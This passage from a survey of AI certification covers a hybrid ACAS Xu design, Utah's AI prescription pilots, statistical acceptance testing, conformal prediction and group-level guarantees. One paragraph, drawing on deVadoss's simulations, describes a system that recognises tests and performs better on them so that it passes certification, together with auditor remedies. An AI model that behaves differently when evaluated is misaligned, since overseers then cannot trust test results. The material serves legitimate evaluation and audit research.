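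Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. A program that cleared mammograms at random would therefore be wrong about only 3% of those it cleared, so a low error rate among cleared scans is weak evidence in screening. The share of cancers that the software clears is more informative. Constantin also points out that Vara's headline study tested a different use of the software from the one in the certificate. Good results from AI working alongside a radiologist do not show how many cancers it would miss alone, because the radiologist may have caught some that the AI missed.

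### A neural network with a lookup table behind it

The fallback can also be an older system. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) presents a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in lookup tables. Given the position, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft, the system looks up one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Replacing the tables with 45 neural networks can cut the memory needed from about 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes, according to a presentation by Pagetti (2023). However, the networks only approximate the tables, and a wrong turn could cause a collision.

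The hybrid design uses the networks where engineers have shown that they are safe, and the tables elsewhere:

1. Engineers train the networks to reproduce the tables, following the practices of learning assurance.
2. Before the system flies, they use formal verification (mathematical proof about the networks' behaviour) to separate the regions where the networks match the tables from those where a difference could be dangerous.
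3. They keep the parts of the original tables that cover the dangerous regions, as a safety net.
4. In flight, a check module works out which region the current situation belongs to and takes the advice from either the networks or the stored tables.

For the networks, this resembles an envelope, since they are approved for some regions of input and not others. But the operating conditions of the whole system do not shrink. The aircraft still receives advice in every situation that the original tables covered, and only the source of the advice changes.

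This is the most rigorous of the three cases. A proof covers every situation in a region, whereas the X-ray studies sample a few thousand patients. The check module compares a few numbers with stored boundaries, so it need not rely on a network's own confidence. A table is also not subject to the fatigue or loss of skill that can affect a person.

How much memory the hybrid saves depends on how often the networks fail. If engineers had to keep 1% of the tables, the hybrid would need about 43 megabytes, roughly a hundredth of the original. At 10%, it would need about 400. Any weakness in the tables also carries over, because a network that reproduces bad advice passes the comparison. Above all, the method requires a trusted answer for every input. Engineers have those answers here because the networks replace an existing system. But no table lists the correct report for every possible X-ray,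 so the design does not transfer easily to systems that interpret images.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health, a New York company, runs it through an app. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults confirm their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Ten to fifteen minutes later they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

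Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions has a narrow scope. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and that the programme excludes severe acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

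These limits differ in strength. Ordinary software can guarantee that the AI never prescribes a pill, however it assesses the patient. The exclusion of severe acne is weaker, because the app computes the severity score from the photographs. If it underestimates the severity, it may treat a patient it should have referred. Unlike the check module in the collision avoidance system, the app could make the same mistake when it assesses the patient's condition and when it determines whether the case is within its scope.

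Oversight loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on the day the company announced the programme. A physician first approves every prescription for 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details:

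| | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News, citing the company |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | One physician approves each prescription | Two physicians approve each one independently |
| Up to 500 patients | Daily review after the fact | Review of every case, at least weekly |
| Afterwards | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of a 10% sample, plus every side effect or escalated case |

The company told ABC News that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before late December 2026. To move on, the programme needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

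These conditions are sensible, but they provide weak evidence about rare errors. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate would be about 89% to 98%. Even 500 patients without a serious adverse event would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 1 in 170. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so an absence of harm reflects the physicians' work as well as the AI's. The agreement rate may overstate the AI's accuracy if physicians see its proposal before forming their own opinion. The same applies to Nolla's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

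The main protection is that little can go badly wrong with creams for mild acne, which is partly why the company chose acne. A physician who checks one prescription in ten will probably notice a frequent mistake, but could easily miss a rare one, such as the AI misdiagnosing another skin disease as acne.

Utah's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, but only for the services in the company's proposal. Utah has not certified the product, and the agreement explicitly withholds the state's endorsement. It also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI causes. Federal law is not waived, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in *ASCO AI in Oncology* whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

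### Harder cases for the people who remain

The main objection to partial scopes is that they change the work of the people who handle the remaining cases. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see normal scans would face a harder caseload, more fatigue and a higher risk of error. Their sense of what a normal scan looks like could shift, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn it.

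At the first centre in the example, the share of abnormal scans would rise from 30.5% to 57% once the software had cleared 469 scans and left 531 to be read. Reading time would fall by less than the 47% reduction in scans, because the software presumably removes the ones that are quickest to read.

However, reading more normal scans does not necessarily make radiologists more accurate. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal scans in preventive chest X-rays at 1% to 20%, and suggests that reading mostly normal scans can make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormality, because they may stop looking too soon. Both effects are plausible, but neither source measures how radiologists' accuracy changes after software takes over the normal scans. Without that measurement, a regulator knows the software's error rate but not the error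 rate of the whole service.

Hospitals can reduce the risk of radiologists losing practice with a moderate amount of extra reading. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random selection of the scans that the AI called normal, and separately propose such a selection for auditing the AI. One selection could serve both purposes. If the hospital in the example returned a tenth of the cleared scans, radiologists would still read 42% fewer scans than before. The audit would take time to produce results, though, because radiologists would expect to find about three abnormal scans among 500 cleared ones, too few to tell reliably whether the error rate had doubled.

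Lost context is harder to repair. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a further scan even if the X-ray is normal. The software may correctly report the image as normal and falsely reassure the doctor. In their proposed procedure, the doctor who ordered the X-ray can still ask for a radiologist's opinion, which helps if the doctor recognises the need.

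The same problem arose in an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the AI cannot issue new prescriptions, handle addictive drugs or change a treatment plan. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that even within these limits, patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. It recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, and complained that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Nolla, by contrast, worked with the board before the acne pilot began.

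The board's objection applies even if the AI makes every renewal decision correctly. A doctor who renews a prescription may also notice that the patient has a new symptom or no longer needs the drug, and an approval that covers only the renewal doesn't assign that task to anyone. Doctronic's doctors follow up with patients as needed, but someone must first notice which patients need it. A regular appointment after a fixed number of automatic renewals would restore the assessment but use up some of the time that the AI saves.

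## Statistical guarantees: approval based on random testing in a defined domain

Performance envelopes and partial scopes both need a figure for how often the system errs within its limits. Supporters of statistical certification want to base approval mainly on that figure. They think a regulator should approve a learned system if random tests in a precisely defined domain show, with stated confidence, that its failure probability is below a preset limit.

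### The case for random testing

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that a trustworthy learned system differs from a carelessly developed one only in how precisely its developers defined its domain and whether they tested it statistically on that domain. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a process so sensitive to small changes that nobody can predict the result. The model may fail on an input that lies among three or four others it handles well. Any claim about the finished model therefore has to come from measurement, just as claims about a new drug come from randomised trials.

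Their example is a knife for cutting vegetables, "trained" on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. Its owner finds that it fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and hardly works outside the kitchen. A buyer learns little from the description "for vegetables". A useful certificate would give the probability that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The figure would probably differ for commercial kitchens or for households in China.

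Random testing requires no access to the model's weights and no theory of why the model errs. It works for any outcome testers can count, including wrong answers, biased decisions and inappropriate statements. Unlike a performance envelope, a random sample also includes errors whose causes nobody thought to write down, in proportion to how often they occur.

### A domain, a minimum and a fresh sample

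Nessler and colleagues call the resulting quality "functional trustworthiness". It has three elements:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it;
2. minimum performance requirements that reflect the acceptable risks;
3. a statistically valid test of those requirements on independent random samples.

The definition of the domain describes in words how someone could collect one random case at a time, because nobody can list the probability of every possible input. It includes details such as the camera's resolution or the way staff position a patient for an X-ray. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, shows why the definition must include the sampling procedure, using the example of a system that checks painted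 metal parts for scratches. Of these parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. If testers pick parts at random, the system can score 80% while getting every red part wrong. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a system that scores 80% must get at least 60% of the red parts right.

A verbal definition of the domain leaves room for interpretation. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. They define the true domain as what reasonably informed readers would jointly take the text to mean. This is workable, but it makes the guarantee less precise than it looks. Two testers who disagree about whether a holiday flat is a private household will sample different kitchens, and confidence intervals don't account for that disagreement.

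In conventional risk management, engineers calculate the risk from a given likelihood of failure. Nessler and colleagues reverse this for learned models. The risk analysis sets the highest acceptable likelihood of each harmful error, and developers must meet these limits as a minimum requirement. Pai, for example, derives a permitted miss rate for the aircraft braking system.

Testers should draw the test cases after training has finished, and nothing about those cases may reach the model or its engineers beforehand. Nessler and colleagues write, "Any violation of this strict information separation is cheating". They allow testers to use some synthetic data, or to sample critical situations more often and reweight the results, if a precise mathematical argument supports it.

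### Against fixed test sets and rules for training data

Under these principles, an authority cannot assemble one excellent test set and run every product on it. A shared test set helps researchers compare methods, but once market access depends on the score, nobody can be sure that information about the test set will stay out of training. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer who fails, adjusts the model and tries again has already learned something about the test. Each assessment therefore needs new cases, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each, which is expensive.

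Nessler and colleagues also reject rules that require representative training data, as part of a wider criticism of the EU's AI legislation. Some examples influence a model more than others, so balanced data do not guarantee balanced behaviour. Developers may also have good reasons to unbalance the data. If a pedestrian detector performs poorly in fog, they may want a much higher share of foggy images than occurs in real driving, and a rule requiring realistic proportions would prevent this.

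They are right that only tests of the finished model can establish how it performs. But they go too far in calling restrictions on training data "at best futile", because testers can learn from the data where to search, as with the facial emotion system. The 2025 white paper, which all three also signed, is more moderate. It describes the belief that performance tests alone can settle the quality of an AI system as an illusion, and its auditors also examine data collection, preparation and training.

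### The TÜV AUSTRIA scheme and what its auditors found

TÜV AUSTRIA began work on an audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, which covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The current catalogue has 13 sections that follow a system from its first specification to its use. They cover software security, ethics, data protection and, above all, "functional requirements". According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* page, certification is still limited to supervised learning.

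The company has audited several systems in production. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes, though not how often each occurred:

- Developers trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and intended it for all of Europe.
- They imitated certain operating conditions with image filters and never collected images in those conditions.
- They put images from one video sequence into both the training data and the test data.
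- They normalised the data or selected features before separating the test data, so the test data influenced the training.
- They used too few test cases to support a confident conclusion.
- They found systematic weaknesses in unusual cases and ignored them because the overall score looked good enough.

Several of these are forms of data leakage, in which the model gets information during training that it should not have. In a well-known case, researchers developed a model for detecting pneumonia with 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and the model could score well by recognising patients. Performance fell when they revised the split so that no patient appeared in both sets.

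Such mistakes do not show up in the score. A tester could apply the right formula to leaked data and report a narrow confidence interval around a wrong number. The audits therefore support random testing, but they also show that an assessor must check where the sample came from before trusting the result.

The certificate confirms that a system meets the requirements in TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and is not the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires.

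### From a count of errors to a verdict

Once the domain is fixed, a test leads to a decision in four steps:

1. The assessor sets a limit L on the failure probability and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Testers draw n random inputs and count the wrong outputs, k.
3. They calculate the upper confidence bound on the failure probability.
4. The system passes if the bound is no higher than L.

The system counts as inadequate until the evidence shows otherwise. The FDA's draft guidance takes the same approach to performance goals for medical devices.

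Each output is either right or wrong, so testers can use an exact binomial test. It gives the probability that a system exactly at the limit would make k errors or fewer by luck:

P(k or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to i = k. At 95% confidence, the system passes if this probability is at most 5%. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must be right more than 90% of the time and scores 94%. With 100 test cases, luck would produce such a score 11.7% of the time, so the system fails. With 200 cases the figure is 3.2%, and the system passes with the same score.

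A small test can also reject systems that meet the required limit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) uses a 5% limit on failure probability, a 97.5% confidence level and a sample of 400 cases, which together allow a system at most 11 errors, or 2.75% of the sample. A system with a true failure probability of 2% would pass about 89% of the time, but one at 3%, still well within the limit, would pass only about 46% of the time.

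Testers can plan for both kinds of mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula for a system whose true failure probability p is expected to be below the limit:

n ≥ (a · √(p(1 − p)) + b · √(L(1 − L)))² ÷ (L − p)².

Here a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted chances of failing the good system and passing one at the limit. For chances of 10% and 2.5%, a is 1.28 and b is 1.96. With a limit of 5% and a true rate of 2.5%, about 630 cases are enough. If both rates are five times lower, the number rises to about 3,260, and this growth is the main difficulty for systems that must almost never fail.

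Repeated attempts weaken the test. If a developer submits ten versions of a model that are all exactly at the limit, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of attempts. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend such corrections whenever testers check several requirements on the same data. That seems stricter than necessary if the certificate depends on passing every check, because a system that violates one of ten requirements must still pass the test for that requirement, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

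### How many images the braking system needs

Pai's figure of 26,393 independent images for the aircraft braking system comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far the average of a random sample is likely to differ from the true average. The permitted miss rate is 12.4%, and the highest measured rate that Pai accepts is 10%. Half of the difference is the tolerance, 0.012, and the other half is a safety margin.

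An exact binomial test needs far fewer. The table shows how many images would establish each limit if the detector missed 10% of them, with an error chance of 0.001:

| Limit on the true miss rate | Hoeffding's inequality | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (Pai's tolerance of 0.012) | 26,393 | about 6,500 |
| 12.4% (the whole margin) | 6,599 | about 1,750 |

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as possible, like a detector that misses half of all images. The miss rate of a detector that is usually right varies less from sample to sample, and the binomial test takes advantage of this. (Pai's formula also guards against errors in both directions, but this explains only a small part of the difference.)

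A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 10% would miss more than 10% of a 1,750-image sample about half the time, and would then fail the test. Its developers would need either a better detector or a larger sample.

### Why bounds from training data are usually too loose

Developers have far more training data than test data, so it would be convenient to derive the guarantee from the training data. The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for in its guidance make this possible in principle, and Pai suggests that the same formula can determine the size of the training set.

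For training data, however, the formula needs an extra term. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen without reference to the data. Training does the opposite, because it searches a huge number of possible models for one that does well on exactly these examples, and some will do well by luck. A valid bound has to cover every model that the search could have selected. If there are M of them, the 2 inside the logarithm of Pai's formula becomes 2M:

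n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

A small network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With Pai's tolerance (ε = 0.012) and error chance (δ = 0.001), the training set would need about 77 billion images. A training set of 26,393 images would guarantee only that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by no more than about 20, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

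More refined bounds focus on the models that training is likely to produce, but for large networks they are usually still far above the error measured in fresh tests. A held-out test set avoids this problem because the model is fixed before anyone draws the sample, so M is 1.

### Conformal prediction

An acceptance test produces a single pass-or-fail result for a model, whereas conformal prediction changes the system's output to a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The common "split" version, which *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes, uses a calibration set of labeled examples that developers kept out of training.

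Suppose a model sorts airport signs into "no entry", "runway" and "taxiway", and gives each label a probability. The developers want it to output a set of labels that contains the right one at least 80% of the time, and they have nine calibration images.

1. For each image, they compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A high score means that the model did badly.
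2. They sort the scores: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90.
3. They multiply the target by the number of images plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and take the eighth score, 0.60. (If the result is not a whole number, they round up.)
4. For a new image, the system lists every label that would score 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

If the model gives a new image 0.55 for "no entry", 0.42 for "runway" and 0.03 for "taxiway", the set contains "no entry" and "runway". If it gives 0.97 for "no entry", the set contains only that label.

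This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the nine others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It takes one of the first eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets become large, and a set that lists every label always contains the right one but is useless. A regulator who accepts this kind of guarantee therefore also needs to know how large the sets are.

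The promise is that

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the chosen error rate, here 20%. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this, while a camera moved from a dry airport to a foggy one does not.

The 80% probability is an average over all inputs and all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, so it is not guaranteed to hold in fog or for the one calibration set they have. With nine images, the true share for a particular calibration set would typically lie between 57% and 96%. With 1,000 images, it would typically lie between about 78% and 82%.

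The method also works for numerical outputs. In the paper on control systems, the score is the amount by which a prediction exceeds the true value. Engineers subtract a suitable margin from each new prediction to get a lower limit that the true value meets or exceeds with the chosen probability. *SafePath* (2025) uses conformal prediction to select safe routes for automated vehicles from those a language model generates.

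The application closest to certification is a camera system that finds the runway during landing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes Airbus researchers, enlarges the box that a detector draws around the runway so that it contains the real runway at a chosen level of risk. The paper also proposes a performance measure that gives credit for detections that meet this guarantee, and it presents the work as a step towards certifying such systems. The enlarged box is useful to a landing system, but one approach produces many images of the same runway, so a guarantee for a randomly drawn image does not automatically hold for a whole landing.

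### Risk control

Risk control is a method for choosing a system setting, such as the confidence threshold below which the system abstains, so that a particular error rate stays below a limit. deVadoss draws on a version called Learn-then-Test, which tests each possible threshold as a separate claim.

Suppose the error rate among answered cases must not exceed 5%, and the developers want 95% confidence. They decide in advance to test the strictest threshold first and then move to looser ones until one fails. Invented results from a calibration set could look like this:

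| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper 95% bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | Pass |
| Medium | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | Pass |
| Loose | 700 | 29 | 4.1% | 5.6% | Fail |

The developers choose the medium threshold. With the loose one, the system would answer 200 more cases, and its measured error rate is below 5%, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate above 5%.

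Testing several thresholds normally requires a correction for repeated attempts. The fixed order makes this unnecessary, because an unsafe threshold can be selected only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Schweighofer and colleagues propose the same procedure for testing successive versions of a model.

The procedure guarantees that, in at least 95% of calibrations, it will not select a threshold with a true error rate above 5%. This guarantee depends on the calibration cases being independent random draws from the conditions of use, the model staying the same, and nobody having chosen the order of the tests after seeing the results. It suits certification better than the basic conformal guarantee because it applies to the threshold the product will use. However, the 5% limit applies to the average over all the cases the system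 answers, so the error rate for a small group could be much higher.

### Proposals and trials from 2025 and 2026

Most recent attempts to base certificates on these methods are proposals. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) divides certification into two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. Testers then check the system with a tool called RoMA, which applies random disturbances to an image and measures the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these values are normally distributed, or can be mathematically transformed to be so, RoMA can estimate the probability of a rare failure from a moderate number of samples. An extension averages the results over many images of one category.

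On small networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, where the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl also illustrate the approach with an emergency braking system for cars and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they give no results from a real system. An estimate that can be off by up to 1% is of little use for checking a limit that low. They also propose using Hoeffding's inequality for the final bound, which would require more than two billion billion samples for a tolerance of one in a billion at 99% confidence.

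The method also measures something narrower than failure probability, which is how often a disturbance changes the model's answer on images it already classifies correctly. It therefore leaves out a pedestrian whom the model fails to recognise even without a disturbance. Research on "certified robustness" proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output for a given input, but that output may be wrong, so the proof does not give a failure probability either.

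deVadoss examines what happens when the maker has an interest in the result. A maker who defines the domain can give extra weight to the inputs that the system handles well. In 500 simulated deployments with eight kinds of input each, 421 had a true failure probability above the 5% limit. With an honest description of the domain, such a system passed 0.2% of the time. With a slanted one, it passed 45.7% of the time. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix of inputs with the real one after deployment and charging the maker according to the squared differences. No affordable charge makes complete honesty the best choice in every case, because a very small distortion costs almost nothing. But a sufficiently high charge brought the rate of wrongful passes back to 0.2%.

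A system could also behave better when it recognises a test. If a system with a true failure probability of 6% recognises every test and fails 60% less often on them, it passes 74% of the time. The proposed remedy is for auditors to select cases secretly from real use and judge them afterwards. They commit to the selection beforehand in encrypted form so that they cannot change it later. All these results come from simulations, and the remedies require access to real traffic and an independent judge of the right answers.

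*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports a trial assessment of a real facial emotion recogniser, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It concludes that the result does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity, and it does not replace the procedure the Act prescribes. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not establish compliance either, because that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a product works.

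### Chatbots and other open-ended systems

Random testing needs a distribution to sample from, and critics can object that a chatbot has none, a point Nessler and colleagues largely accept. In most applications the input comes from outside, such as a patient's X-ray or the view from a car. A chatbot's users make up the input themselves, and if they dislike the answer, they rephrase the question until they get what they want. Attackers search for a particular output in the same way, so a low error rate on random prompts does not predict what a determined user can find.

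They respond by narrowing what is certified. Testers can sample typical first prompts and measure how often the answers are factually correct or discriminatory. They can also test whether a chatbot produces unethical content that nobody asked for, since this test excludes users who are trying to provoke it. A provider with records of real conversations could draw such a sample fairly easily.

This makes the method usable for a small part of what chatbots do. After the first answer, each prompt depends on the system's last answer, so a new version of the model changes the distribution of inputs as well as outputs. deVadoss lists such feedback among the problems that the proposed remedies leave unsolved. A certificate for first prompts could reasonably cover a service that answers single questions about bus times or tax forms, but it would cover only the beginning of a long conversation or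 of a task that an assistant carries out in many steps.

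## Does a good average protect particular groups and conditions?

A system can meet a limit on its failure probability over all inputs and still fail often in one group or condition, if it does well elsewhere. Some accept this because the average determines how much harm the system does in total. Aviation's safety objectives also apply to averages, and Pai defines each one as an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event per flight. Others want a minimum level of performance for each important group and condition, as in the railway example, where a limit on missed people had to hold for every skin colour.

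### Total harm and individual risk

If a device errs in 2% of cases and hospitals use it on 100,000 patients, they should expect about 2,000 errors, however the errors are distributed among groups. Supporters of averages can add that requiring a minimum accuracy for every group may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 10,000 people have an eye disease, 9,000 of them in group A and 1,000 in group B. Doctors currently find 60% of cases in both groups. A new device finds 90% in group A and 70% in group B, or 88% overall. If the regulator requires 80% in every group and therefore approves the device only for group A, 100 fewer people in group B get a diagnosis than if it had approved the device for both groups.

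Suppose instead that doctors already find 75% of cases in group B, perhaps because a specialist clinic serves it. If everyone uses the device, 8,800 people get a diagnosis, compared with 8,850 if only group A uses it. The device's average is 88% in both versions of the example, so the average does not show which decision is better. Even a regulator who cares only about total harm needs the figures for each group and has to compare them with the care that group would otherwise get.

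Patients also have reason to care about conditional performance, because accurate predictions for other people don't help them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients that a drug will probably lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. If under-25s made up 5% of patients, such ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

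### Clustered misses in the braking system

In Pai's aircraft braking system, the detector examines 12 images of each no-entry sign, and the component confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. If the detector missed the sign in 10% of images, with each miss independent of the others and the rate constant, the component would overlook about 0.5 signs in 10,000, well within the objective of 2 in 10,000.

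Now let the miss rate vary between approaches while the average stays at 10%. Suppose that the detector misses half of the images in one approach out of ten, for example when a low sun shines into the camera, and about 5.6% in the rest. The binomial formula then gives:

| Approaches | Share | Miss rate per image | Signs overlooked in these approaches | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
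| Difficult | 10% | 0.5 | 38.7% | 3.87% |
| Others | 90% | 0.056 | about 1 in a million | about 0.0001% |
| All | 100% | 0.1 | | about 3.9% |

The detector meets Pai's limit of 0.1 for single images, but the component would miss nearly 200 times as many signs as the objective allows. Almost all of the missed signs come from the difficult approaches.

This detector and one with a constant miss rate both miss 10% of images, so tests on separately drawn images cannot distinguish them. Tests on complete approaches can, because in 200 approaches this detector would overlook about eight signs and the constant-rate detector almost certainly none.

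Limiting the miss rate in each condition would also solve the problem. If the rate is at most 0.124 in every condition and misses are independent within each approach, the component meets the objective in every condition and therefore overall. To meet only the overall objective, developers would have to reduce the miss rate in difficult approaches from 0.5 to just under 0.18.

Pai also requires that the share of missed images in a sequence of 12 not exceed 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This could catch clusters of misses, since the difficult approaches would exceed the limit about 98% of the time. However, a detector with a constant miss rate of 10% would also exceed it in about one approach in nine, so engineers would have to specify how often a sequence may do so.

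### Right once and right every time

The braking system's confirmation rule tolerates scattered misses, so misses are harmful there when they cluster. When a system has to be right every time, scattered errors do more damage. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 AI models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They included only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

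If each model had always failed on the same questions, its consistent score would have matched its single-try score. The drop means that the models are unreliable on many more questions than they get wrong in any one run. Errors were also uneven across kinds of task, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers. The questions came from known failures, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability in ordinary use. But it does show that a model can have a high average on single tries and a much lower rate of consistently correct answers. A certificate should therefore set a bound on whatever matters in use, such as the number of signs overlooked per taxi operation or the share of questions answered correctly every time.

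### Why no method can give a guarantee for every input

Data alone cannot provide a useful guarantee for each individual input, which a regulator might demand to avoid choosing groups. Barber and colleagues explain why, using a theorem they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The theorem covers distribution-free methods that give a range or set of answers instead of a single one, such as conformal prediction. A method is "distribution-free" if its guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from.

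Let C(x) be the range that a method gives for input x, Y the right answer and α the accepted error rate. The guarantee of conformal prediction holds only on average over all inputs. A guarantee for individual inputs would be

P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

According to the theorem, any distribution-free method that achieves this must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input, except inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly. The doctor could only tell patients that their blood pressure might change by any amount.

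The reason is that no earlier patient had exactly this patient's age, weight, history and symptoms. Data on similar patients help only if similar patients respond similarly, and a distribution-free method can't assume that they do. This patient could respond completely differently, and the existing data would look the same. A valid range must therefore allow for that response, and because nothing limits how different it could be, the range can't be limited either. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the method has to allow for the worst case at practically every input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility from a general analysis of how short such ranges can be.

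The theorem does not apply in some cases. If a device's only input is five yes-or-no answers, there are just 32 possible inputs, and testers can collect data on each. If engineers assume that outcomes change smoothly from one input to the next, some methods approach the individual guarantee as the data grow. The proofs for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu cover every input in a region because the engineers already have a trusted answer for each. With a camera system, however, images almost never recur exactly, a small change in an image can alter the output, and nobody has a table of right answers.

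Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, that ranges be right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to make the ranges wide enough that they are wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if every error fell within one such group, the ranges would be wrong for at most 5% of its members. But this requires much wider ranges, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. The requirement is so hard to meet because it covers every conceivable group, including one chosen to include the patients whose ranges are wrong.

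The same arithmetic applies to the failure probability of a finished model:

failure probability within a group ≤ overall failure probability ÷ the group's share of use.

An assessor who knows only the average would need it to be at most 2 in a million to be sure that the braking system meets its objective of 2 in 10,000 in every condition that makes up 1% of taxi operations.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

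Useful guarantees are possible if the assessor names the groups beforehand. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, splits the calibration data by group and calculates a separate threshold for each.

*SimplexUQ* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, uses a constructed example to show why this helps. Suppose a model's prediction errors are spread evenly between zero and a maximum that is twice as high for a group making up 5% of cases. A single threshold chosen to cover 90% of all cases covers 92.3% of the majority and 46.2% of the small group. Separate thresholds raise the small group's coverage to 90%, but its ranges become about twice as wide. The model is no more accurate for these people, although a doctor who sees the wider range knows how uncertain the prediction is.

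Mondrian prediction requires groups that do not overlap, but a patient may be both a woman and over 65. Barber and colleagues therefore give each patient the widest range that any of that patient's groups needs. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) argues that this can be infeasible to compute and can produce needlessly wide ranges, and it proposes a method that handles overlapping groups directly. However, Barber and colleagues prove that the impossibility returns if the groups are varied enough to pick out any subset of a sample that is about twice as large as the data set.

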